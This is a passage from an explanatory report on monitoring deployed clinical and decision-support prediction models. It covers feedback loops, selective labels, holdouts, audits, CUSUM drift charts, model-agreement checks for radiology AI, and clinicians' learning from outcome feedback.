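Sensitivity and AUROC are highest in the column with the most deaths. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen even in a simple setting, with one treatment and one yes-or-no characteristic of the patient. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and gives the treatment only to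 the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model separates them at least as well as before.

A rise or fall in AUROC after a model goes live can therefore mean either that the model helped or that it did harm. Within this simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that an analyst can tell which if she knows whether the predicted event is good or bad and whether doctors previously treated everybody or nobody. Suppose the event is bad and doctors now treat only the high-risk patients. A fall in AUROC then means that the model helped if doctors previously treated nobody, but that it did harm if they previously treated everybody. Real services rarely start from treating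 everybody or nobody, so the rule is hard to apply directly.

The same paper shows that if a model is well calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, it hasn't changed anyone's risk, so it has been useless for choosing treatment. In the 1,000-patient example, the flagged group could match its predicted 40% after deployment only if the alert made no difference to what happened to them. A hospital that requires an alert's calibration to stay stable is in effect ruling out alerts that improve outcomes.

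Training a model for accuracy can be unsafe even when the model accounts for the effect of its own predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests such models in simulations. Accounting for this effect could improve accuracy dramatically, but the paper warns that a system deployed to maximise accuracy may prescribe too much or too little care. For example, a prediction of death is usually accurate if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment.

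### Retraining on distorted records

Suppose the developer updates the model with the records from the second column of the table. The new model estimates a 20% risk for patients like the 200. If the hospital's alert threshold is 25%, the alert stops firing for them, doctors stop giving the extra treatment, and the number of events in the next 1,000 patients rises from 80 to 120. The next update restores the 40% estimate, and the alert returns. The hospital would alternate between a good model and a bad one, even though each was trained correctly on the latest data.

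When doctors make smaller adjustments, the score can settle at a level that leaves patients undertreated. Suppose doctors treat in proportion to the score, giving the full treatment at 40% and half of it at 20%. Successive updates put the risk at 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, before eventually settling near 27%. The predictions then match the records, but the patients get only two-thirds of the treatment they need, and about 53 of the 200 have the event, instead of the 40 expected with full treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and concludes that a stable score isn't necessarily desirable.

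Recording the treatment helps only if some similar patients went without it. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the data can't be used to estimate those patients' risk without treatment. If doctors treat most of them, the untreated ones are probably those who looked well despite the alert, so comparing them with the treated patients brings back the selection problem.

Selective labels can also spoil retraining, even when the predictions don't change anyone's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the correct one as the range of possible models allows. Their proof uses an artificial case with two types of applicant, both of which always have a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The simple model can either score both types equally or favour the rarer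 one, which makes up 10% of applicants. With complete data, it would score them equally. But once a lender favours the rarer type and accepts nobody else, it has repayment records only for that type. Each retraining then makes the model favour that type more strongly, because there are no records from rejected applicants to correct it.

The researchers propose including the rejected cases in training, under worst-case assumptions about how they would have turned out. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method produced a model closer to one trained on complete data than the other methods they tested did. But the developer has to know how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, and can't learn this from accepted cases alone. When the researchers estimated it from data, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random.

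### Withholding the advice at random

The most direct way to observe Y(0) is a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases in which staff don't see the advice. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that a random holdout works like a clinical trial, because comparing the two groups shows the effect of the score and the resulting treatment. The holdout also gives the developer undistorted data for the next update. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that holdout patients can have all the same treatments, but their doctors don't get the score. The holdout therefore measures risk under ordinary care without the model, not risk without care.

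The main difficulty is sample size. If the hospital withholds the alert from 20 of the 200 flagged patients, it can expect 8 events among them, and the 95% margin of error around the 40% is about 21 percentage points. The true risk could be anywhere from 19% to 61%, a range that includes the 20% seen in treated patients. To estimate the risk to within 5 points, the hospital would need to withhold the alert from about 370 flagged patients. At 20 a year, that would take more than 18 years, and by then the patients and treatments would have changed. Fifty hospitals that each withheld it from 20 patients could estimate the risk to within about 3 points in one year by pooling their data.

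The ethical objection to a holdout is that the hospital withholds an alert it believes to be useful. If the treatment works as well as in the example, a holdout of 20 flagged patients leads to about four extra events, and a holdout of 370 to about 74. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that the alternatives do more harm in total, because a holdout limits the harm from bad predictions to the people in it, while an outdated or wrongly retrained model gives bad predictions to everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm with a well-chosen holdout grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a service with eight times as many patients has four times the harm.

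The case study is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors don't give it to everybody. Women in the holdout would get no score at their first scan, and their doctors would follow best practice in deciding whether to give them aspirin.

The argument about total harm is sound if the model becomes outdated and no better correction exists. But it doesn't settle what the hospital owes to a woman in the holdout, who bears the harm while later patients benefit. That objection is weakest when an alert is new, because nobody yet knows whether it helps.

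### Checking random cases and comparing decision-makers

For selective labels, the equivalent of a holdout is a randomised audit, in which the service checks the outcomes of a random sample of cases it would otherwise never examine. If it gives each case a 10% chance of being audited, each audited case represents ten cases. Audits suit work where a check does little harm, such as a second look at scans passed as normal. They are harder to justify where a check could do serious harm, so few courts would release defendants at random and no hospital would catheterise a random sample of patients who look healthy.

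Delayed outcomes limit what an audit can establish. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (Deng, 2026) studies banks that approve low-risk transactions automatically, block high-risk ones and send the rest to analysts. The paper proves that past audits can't by themselves guarantee anything about the current error rate. Today's automatic decisions could all be right or all be wrong, and the audit results so far would be the same, because today's outcomes haven't arrived yet. To draw a conclusion about the current rate, the bank has to assume a limit on how fast it can change. If the bank tolerates 2% errors, assumes a rise of at most 0.1 points a week, and has audits that are eight weeks old on average, then the audits must show that the error rate was below 1.2%.

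Audits also take up some of the analysts' time that automation was meant to save. In one of Deng's tests, which simulated audits of real transactions, the system handled 84.4% of cases automatically. Analysts reviewed the other 15.6% and audited about a tenth of the automated cases, which added 8.5 points and brought their share to 24.1% of all cases. The test assumed that the error rate didn't change over time. Auditing too few cases delays the start of automation at the bank, while auditing too many makes the total workload rise again.

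Where random audits are unacceptable, differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this approach to Lakkaraju and colleagues. Suppose the court in the bail example also has a lenient judge, who gets a similar group of 100 defendants and releases 90, of whom 16 miss a hearing. The strict judge released 60, of whom 6 missed a hearing. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 30 more, then 10 of those 30 miss a hearing. The court can therefore estimate their risk at 33% without releasing anyone as an experiment.

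The calculation depends on the court assigning cases to judges roughly at random, and on the judges agreeing about which defendants are riskier, even though some judges release more defendants than others. If the lenient judge gets the minor cases, or assesses risk differently, the 33% is meaningless. The method also provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detains. Emergency departments might use the same method to compare doctors who order many tests with those who order few, since patients who arrive on a given shift have little choice of doctor.

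### Reweighting and bounds

Reweighting tries to correct for selection using existing data. If doctors test a quarter of the patients of some type, each tested patient can stand for three untested ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) sets out two assumptions that reweighting requires. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of observing the outcome must not depend on the outcome. Every type of person must also have some chance of having their outcome observed, and this assumption fails if a strict threshold rules some types out.

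The first assumption fails in the heart study because doctors test patients for reasons that the ECG doesn't show. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the model's inputs left the AUROC among untested patients at 0.378, the same as without weights. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which included clinical signs missing from the model's inputs, raised it to 0.638. A real hospital doesn't know those probabilities, but it could estimate them better if doctors recorded why they ordered each test. Training only on visible disease also raised the AUROC to 0.638 without weights, but this requires labels that distinguish the types of disease.

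Bounds need fewer assumptions but give less precise answers. In the bail example, 6 of the 100 defendants missed a hearing and 40 have unknown outcomes, so the true rate lies between 6% and 46%. The lenient judge's records narrow the range to between 16% and 26%, because 16 missed a hearing and only 10 outcomes are unknown. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies bounds to the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. A service could use such a ranking to decide which records to follow up first.

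Even wide bounds can be enough to make a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to test whether an algorithm already in use could be improved, whatever the missing outcomes are. If it could, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not yet include its empirical applications.

Bounding a new model's effect on patients' outcomes requires stronger assumptions, because the records contain each patient's outcome under only one model. One assumption in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) is that patients do better under a more accurate model when its prediction for them is correct, and worse when it is wrong. This would make sense if staff follow a more accurate model more readily, even when it is wrong. It would fail in a hospital where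 staff ignore every model.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Some outcomes can never be known, such as whether a patient in a coma would have woken up if doctors hadn't withdrawn life support. Shen and colleagues studied this problem in 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022. For 1,429 of them, or 57%, nobody could tell from the records whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867, and the other 562 had suffered organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

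Counting all these patients as failures to recover largely trains a model to predict when doctors stop treatment. Leaving them out is no better, because 68% of the remaining 1,068 patients recovered, and a model trained only on that group is likely to be too optimistic about those left out. The researchers instead used judgements from an earlier study, in which three to five experts read a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Most of the estimates were 1% or lower.

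They compared models trained with different amounts of weight on those judgements. Three are shown here. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
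| Moderate weight on expert judgement | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on expert judgement | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models have nearly the same AUROC, but their probabilities are very different, and families and doctors may use those probabilities to decide whether to continue treatment. The first model gives patients whose outcomes nobody saw far higher chances of recovery than the experts do. The third agrees with the experts but is badly wrong about patients whose outcomes are known. Its Brier score is 0.407, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting a 50% chance for everybody. Even the second model does slightly worse on known outcomes than a forecast of 68% for every patient, which would score 0.218.

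Shen and colleagues treat the choice between these models as a trade-off that clinicians should make openly, and they don't claim that the experts were right. Expert review also takes a lot of clinical time, so they don't suggest that every hospital should collect it. The larger worry is that the experts trained in hospitals that withdraw treatment from patients like these. If that practice has made them too pessimistic, a model that agrees with them more closely will be more wrong, and no one can detect the error from the records of patients who died after treatment was withdrawn.

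## Using outcomes to detect that a system is getting worse

A model can get worse while its code stays the same, as in the earlier example of a Lyme disease model that fails when a hospital starts testing everybody. Factories and hospitals have long used statistical methods to notice such changes, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes adapting them to AI.

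These methods are meant to separate ordinary scatter, which quality engineers call common-cause variation, from an unexpected change in the process, which they call special-cause variation. A sepsis model that misses three patients one week and none the next may be working as well as before. The hospital wants an alarm that ignores such scatter but goes off soon after a real change, but making the alarm less sensitive to scatter also makes it slower to detect a real change.

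### What to track

The most direct check is calibration within a band of predicted risk. If 15% of the patients scored at about 10% have the event, the model now underestimates their risk.

Hospitals also track predictive values, which are closer to what staff experience. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the event, and the negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who don't have the event. Both depend on how common the event is. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of the alerts are correct. If only 5% have it during a quiet season, 30% are correct. Nurses will notice that more of the alerts are false, even though the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it as reliably as before.

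Subgroup results matter because an average can hide a large failure in one group. Suppose nine in ten patients in the 10% risk band come from the main hospital, and 10% of them have the event. The rest come from a new clinic, and 30% of them have it. The rate for the whole band is only 12%.

Overall accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide to these changes. Suppose the 10% band holds a tenth of the hospital's patients, and its event rate rises from 10% to 15%. If the band lies below the alert threshold, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. If the band lies above the threshold, accuracy rises, because more of the alerts are correct.

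### Why a monthly figure makes a poor alarm

Suppose a small hospital has 100 patients a month in the 10% band, and a manager investigates whenever 15 or more of them have the event. If the true rate stays at 10%, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every 14 months. If the true rate rises to 15%, nearly half of all months will still have fewer than 15 events.

Raising the trigger to 20 events almost eliminates false alarms, but the manager will wait more than nine months on average to learn that the rate has risen to 15%. The rule is slow because it ignores earlier months. Counts of 16, 17 and 18 events in consecutive months are strong evidence of a change, but none of them reaches 20, so the rule raises no alarm. A change in the middle of a month is even harder to detect, because patients from before the change dilute that month's figure.

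### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward from one patient to the next. To set it up, the hospital chooses the event rate it expects and a worse rate that it wants to detect, here 10% and 15%. Each patient's outcome then adds a step to a running sum:

- If the event happens, the step is ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405.
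- If it doesn't happen, the step is ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057.

The analyst keeps a running sum of the evidence that the event rate has changed from 10% to 15%. For each patient, she adds the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability at 15% and its probability at 10%. An event is one and a half times as likely at the higher rate, so it raises the sum. The sum drops slightly when a patient has no event, because that outcome is a little less likely at 15%. The analyst never lets the sum fall below zero, and an alarm goes off when it passes a limit such as 3.

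| Patient | Event | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.057 | 0 (held at zero) |
| 2 | Yes | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | No | −0.057 | 0.348 |
| 4 | No | −0.057 | 0.291 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.405 | 0.696 |
| 6 | No | −0.057 | 0.639 |

About seven patients without the event cancel out one patient with it. If the true rate is 10%, the average step is 0.10 × 0.405 − 0.90 × 0.057 = −0.011, so the sum keeps drifting back to zero. At 15%, the average step is +0.012, so the sum climbs. The average step is zero at a rate of about 12.4%, so the chart is slow to detect a rise to 12% or 13%.

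The floor at zero keeps earlier good results from masking a later decline. Without it, 1,000 patients at the expected rate would lower the sum to about −11. If the rate then rose to 15%, the sum would need nearly 900 more patients to return to zero.

Dividing the limit of 3 by the average step of 0.012 gives an estimate of about 245 patients before the alarm. The real average is about 180, because the floor cuts off the downward runs. A larger hospital that scores 20 patients a day in this band would reach 180 in nine days. But if the outcome is an event within 30 days, the label delay adds another 30, and the alarm comes about 39 days after the change. By then the hospital has scored 780 patients in the band, and about 39 more of them will have the event than the model predicted. Most of the wait is label delay, so an outcome the hospital could observe sooner would help it more than a better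 chart.

### Choosing the limit

The limit of 3 is only an example. In practice, a statistician starts with how often the hospital can tolerate a false alarm, simulates many runs in which nothing has changed, and picks the limit that produces false alarms at that rate. The table gives approximate averages for the same chart at 20 patients a day, not counting the label delay.

| Limit | Time to detect a rise to 15% | Time between false alarms if the rate stays at 10% |
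|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 patients (5 days) | 500 patients (under 4 weeks) |
| 3 | 180 patients (9 days) | 1,800 patients (3 months) |
| 4 | 260 patients (13 days) | 5,300 patients (9 months) |
| 5 | 340 patients (17 days) | 15,000 patients (2 years) |

Raising the limit by one point delays detection by about four days but cuts false alarms to roughly a third. That is worthwhile when labels already take 30 days to arrive. At the small hospital with 100 patients a month, a limit of 6 would detect the change in about four months, compared with more than nine for the rule of 20 events, and both would give a false alarm less than once in 30 years. The advantage over a monthly count is much smaller if the hospital can accept a false alarm every year or so.

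A hospital that runs many charts will get more false alarms. Ten charts like this one, each with a limit of 3 and covering a different ward or group of patients, would together produce a false alarm about every nine days. A hospital that wants subgroup results therefore has to raise the limit on each chart and accept slower detection, or use a procedure that controls false alarms across all the charts.

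After an alarm, somebody has to find out whether the cause was a change in the patients, the data or the link between them. The chart then starts again from zero.

### Monitoring when treatment changes the outcomes

The simple chart assumes that nobody acts on the scores, so it is distorted when treatment changes patients' outcomes. To address this, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA monitor only the patients who received standard care, and compare each patient's outcome with the predicted risk (*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, 2022).

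The second condition is essential. In the last section's example, 200 of the 1,000 patients have a 40% risk and 800 have a 5% risk. If doctors give extra treatment to half of the high-risk group, 8.9% of the remaining patients have the event. If doctors come to trust the model and treat 90% of that group, the figure falls to 5.9% because fewer of the remaining patients are high-risk. No patient's untreated risk has changed. Within each level of predicted risk, untreated patients still have the event 40% or 5% of the time, so a chart of those rates stays flat.

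This works if either of two assumptions holds. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, those who got extra treatment would have fared the same without it as those who didn't get it. This is reasonable if doctors use only the score to decide who gets extra treatment. If they also use other recorded information, such as a blood test, the analyst can add it to the comparison.

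The alternative allows doctors to use information that nobody records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors spot and treat the sickest patients, so that among those scored at 40%, the untreated ones have a true risk of 30%. The chart is then ten percentage points too low. But if that gap stays constant, a rise from 30% to 35% among the untreated still means a rise from 40% to 45% in the whole group. The analyst must measure changes in percentage points rather than in odds, because the bias has to cancel out by subtraction.

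The constant gap is the more realistic assumption for a ward, but it could stop holding when the model starts to fail. If doctors sense the failure, they may rely more on their own judgement, which changes who goes untreated. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30% when the model and the doctors' behaviour changed at the same time. They consider this case unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

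### Limits that move

A fixed limit also causes problems here, because the mix of untreated patients changes as doctors' trust in the model changes or the developer updates it, and the hospital may have only a rough estimate of how well the model performed at the start. The method therefore recalculates the limit after every patient.

The method uses an initial set of patients to estimate how the predicted risks relate to outcomes. A computer then generates many artificial outcome histories for the patients seen so far, assuming this relationship hasn't changed. The method sets the limit so that only a permitted share of the charts made from these histories have crossed it by that point. If a hospital accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over two years and spreads it evenly, 5% of the artificial charts will have crossed the limit after one year. The real chart adds up the differences between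 outcomes and expected risks, so the hospital doesn't have to specify a rate such as 15% in advance. In simulations, the false alarm rate was too high when the initial set was small and approached its target as the set grew.

Retraining the model can also delay or prevent the alarm. In a simulation with a large change, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. With a smaller change, the alarm went off in fewer than half the runs, because retraining had often corrected the model before enough evidence built up. In that case, the lack of an alarm is a good sign, as long as the developer uses different patients for retraining and monitoring, because reusing patients would bias the chart.

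### Over-trust can hide the failure

Feng and colleagues also simulated three levels of doctors' trust in the model. Doctors either ignored the score, gave extra treatment at a rate equal to the predicted risk, or over-trusted the model, treating nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change in risk affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust had little effect on how long the alarm took. When the change was largest among high-risk patients, more trust delayed the alarm substantially, because doctors treated those patients and so removed them from the monitored group.

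The result is worrying because a hospital usually buys the model to help high-risk patients. If doctors treat all of them, the hospital would need a holdout to check whether these patients' scores are still right.

### A test on records from the pandemic

The team tried the method on 2,434 surgical records from its own university. A model predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation, and patients given at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as having received extra care. The researchers trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and left it unchanged after that. They used 200 later patients to set up the chart, started monitoring in mid-December 2019, and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

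The alarm went off in late 2020, months after the sum started to climb in May, because the evidence built up slowly. Feng and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection had affected many people's health. All three are plausible, but the data can't show which mattered. A change in how doctors choose patients for the drugs could also invalidate the assumption that makes the untreated group a fair comparison.

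The researchers also tested retraining the model after every 10 patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The retrained model's AUROC was 0.59 early in the pandemic and later recovered to 0.63, and the chart gave no alarm. The comparison is biased in favor of retraining, because the second chart took longer to set up and so began monitoring only in October 2020, after the first chart had started to climb. An AUROC of 0.63 is also weak, so a model can pass a test for stable calibration and still be of little use.

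### Six ways to monitor the same model

A later paper compares different designs for one task, predicting whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The doctor can either book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, tested three definitions of a failing model:

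- The average predictive values fall below a set minimum.
- The predictive values fall below a minimum in any of several named subgroups.
- The predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup, such as 80% when the true risk is 65%.

They tested each definition with data from ordinary care and from patients whom researchers had randomly assigned to follow-up, giving six designs. They also included a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment. In each of twelve simulated scenarios, the model deteriorated after the 500th patient.

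The naive chart was the fastest to detect the failure when the change affected everybody, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began acting on the alerts. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the designs that adjusted for treatment, those that tested for overly extreme risks were consistently the most likely to detect the failure. Their advantage tended to be larger when the deterioration was small or affected fewer patients.

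Randomising follow-up sped up detection of changes affecting patients with a follow-up appointment, who were uncommon in ordinary care, but slowed detection of changes affecting patients without one, because it left fewer of them to observe. For the overly extreme risks, ordinary data worked about as well as randomised data, and the paper recommends monitoring these risks with ordinary data as a reasonable choice for this model. The hospital then also doesn't need a preliminary study of how doctors decide on treatment, which the other two definitions require if the data come from ordinary care.

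An alarm about extreme predictions is harder to explain to a manager than "fewer than half of the alerts are now correct". The cause may be one small subgroup, or a fault that was there on the first day, so the hospital would have to check the calibration of every group before it could interpret the alarm as deterioration.

Both methods papers were published before 2025, and their evidence comes from simulations and one set of past records. They show how the charts behave when the researchers know what changed, but not how often they catch real failures in time to help patients. The 2022 method also assumes that outcomes are available immediately, so a service has to add its own label delay to every detection time.

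### When outcomes are few

Many services don't have 20 labelled outcomes a day, because each label requires an expert to read a chart. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the share of correct alerts has fallen from 50% to 40%. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs to review about 150 alerts. To detect a rise in missed cases from 1% to 2% of patients without an alert, it needs to review about 1,000 of those patients.

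Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for tests that need fewer labels but still have a known error rate. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. This is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how many labels their proposal would save.

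The programme first compares the inputs, because this needs no outcomes. An analyst measures how much this month's patients differ from those before deployment, for example in age and test results. She then pools the two groups, randomly splits the pool into two groups of the original sizes 1,000 times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. If fewer than 5% of the splits do, she concludes that the patients have changed. The next test is whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin that clinicians consider important, and it needs labels.

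Dolin and colleagues suggest several ways to use those labels carefully. The hospital can look at results in stages and stop once the answer is clear. It can use an earlier or cheaper outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or a billing code instead of a doctor's review. It can also choose which charts to review, for instance those with the least certain predictions. The model makes more errors than average on these cases, so it would seem to have got worse even if it were stable, unless the test allows for how the hospital chose them.

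Methods that reduce the work of collecting outcomes can miss problems or raise false alarms. Comparing inputs over time won't detect a change in outcomes among patients who otherwise look the same, such as when a new drug halves the risk of a complication. It can also flag harmless changes. Outcomes that are easier to collect can shift for unrelated reasons, such as a new billing rule. Reviewing cases where the model is uncertain will find few of the errors it makes with confidence.

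### Comparing the system with other models

Agreement between models is another substitute for outcomes in radiology, where several models can read the same scan within minutes. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a check of this kind at Stanford for commercial software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. They trained five models of different designs on 18,370 brain scans from a public dataset. Each model reads every new scan separately, and the number that agree with the commercial software indicates how far a radiologist should trust its result. The hospital needs neither access to the software's inner workings nor a label for the new scan.

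The researchers tested the method on 2,919 scans from their hospital, 1,315 of which showed bleeding. The FDA-cleared product was wrong on 592 of the 2,919 scans, or 20%.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one model disagreed with it, compared with 9% where all five agreed. But all five models also agreed with the product on 138 of its errors, almost a quarter of the total. The study's counts imply that 117 of those were scans with bleeding that the product and all five models had missed. Many of the shared errors involved very faint bleeding, which is also hard for radiologists to see.

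To limit unnecessary warnings, the researchers flagged a positive reading only if no more than two of the five models agreed with it, and a negative reading only if none did. They then estimated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists corrected every flagged error, and what share of readings radiologists would review again unnecessarily.

| Scans with bleeding | Accuracy gain, positive readings | False alarms | Accuracy gain, negative readings | False alarms |
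|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the product's accuracy alone. The 38% gain is large because fewer than half of the product's positive readings would be correct when only 5% of scans show bleeding. Flagging positive readings seems worthwhile in all three settings, but flagging negative ones clearly helps only where bleeding is common. All the gains are upper limits, because the study assumed that radiologists always read flagged scans correctly and didn't test the flags with radiologists.

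*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief on this work (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the method's performance also differed by patients' sex, age and race. It adds that each new use needs its own labelled scans for training, which smaller hospitals may not have. *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* (Carey) previews a method from the same laboratory that avoids structured labels by training a model on a hospital's own scans and written reports.

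The Stanford study tested whether disagreement identifies doubtful scans, not whether it reveals that a product is getting worse. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement by the day, week or month to detect that, but they haven't tried it. If images from a new scanner led the product and the five models to make the same errors, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. If the images caused errors only in the five models, agreement would fall even though the product was as accurate as before.

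A hospital that relied on agreement between models would therefore still have to check some of the scans on which they all agreed. Judging from the Stanford counts, if 15% of scans showed bleeding, a random sample of 100 scans that all six models classed as clear would include about three with a missed bleed.

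## How people learn from outcomes when an AI advises them

A monitoring chart can show a hospital that a model has got worse, but it gives the doctor on duty little help in deciding how far to rely on a particular alert. For that, she has only her memory of earlier alerts and whatever she heard about how those patients fared.

### What the operator has to learn

An operator needs to know how good the AI is, how good she is herself, and in which cases each of them is better. Suppose a doctor and an AI both give a yes-or-no answer for every patient. The AI is right in 80% of cases, the doctor on her own is right in 75%, and they disagree in 15%. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the cases must divide like this:

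| | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70% |
| Only the AI right | 10% |
| Only the doctor right | 5% |
| Both wrong | 15% |

The doctor is right 75% of the time if she ignores the AI and 80% if she always follows it. If she could tell in every disagreement which of them was right, she would reach 85%. If she follows the AI in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 77.5%, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI alone.

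The user can learn when to choose her own judgement over the AI's only from cases where the two disagree. Cases where they agree help her judge how far to rely on a shared answer, which is right about 82% of the time.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback leads people to the right conclusions, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) draw on this distinction in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They write that people learn well when feedback is accurate and quick and when they can see features that predict the outcome. Learning is harder when feedback is noisy or late, or when features are missing or hard to interpret.

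The table applies these conditions to three services.

| | When the outcome arrives | How far the operator can trust it | What she can see when she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Within days, usually after her shift | Fairly well, though definitions of sepsis differ | The patient, the vital signs and the score |
| Emergency dispatch | Soon if a team goes, rarely if none does | Poorly, because many other decisions affect it | One line of text, and sometimes the call itself |
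| Child protection | After months or years | Poorly, because a second referral only stands in for harm | The referral, the file and perhaps a home visit |

None of the three cases is a kind learning environment, but the sepsis alert comes closest, even though treatment may prevent the event it predicted. Sending the doctor the final diagnosis would make her learning environment kinder without any change to the alert.

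A clinician who dispatches field teams and also works on them sees for herself when she has been sent to a patient who didn't need her, but she seldom hears about patients who needed a team and didn't get one. She may therefore get better at avoiding unnecessary journeys without getting better at recognizing calls that need a team, and she could easily become too cautious about sending anyone.

Child protection is the most wicked learning environment of the three. A caseworker who closes a referral hears nothing whether the child is safe or the harm continues unreported.

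### Most studies of AI advice give people no chance to learn

Berger and colleagues suspected that research on AI advice had underestimated people because studies rarely showed them outcomes. They went back to the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. The meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

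In the typical study, participants decided 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were not told the outcomes. The doctor in the example would disagree with the AI only four or five times in such a session. Ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in at least some of their conditions, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The other seven reported an average over the whole session, which mixes the early cases with those decided after people had had time to learn.

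The re-analysis measures synergy with Hedges' *g*, which here is the performance of the person and the AI together minus that of the better one alone, in standard deviations. A value of −0.17 means that the pair did about a sixth of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average, under the statistical model.

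| Experimental conditions | Number of results | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Outcome feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Neither of the first two averages is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is tentative (estimated difference 0.34, interval −0.01 to 0.69). When the AI explained its answers, the estimated difference between having feedback and not having it is larger, at 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Feedback made no detectable difference when the AI gave no explanation.

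Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This is plausible. Suppose sepsis alerts list the reasons for their scores, and a doctor learns what happened to the patients. She might notice that alerts based on a single old blood test are usually false, and give the next such alert less weight. If she never learns the outcomes, the reasons may only make every alert more persuasive, including the false ones.

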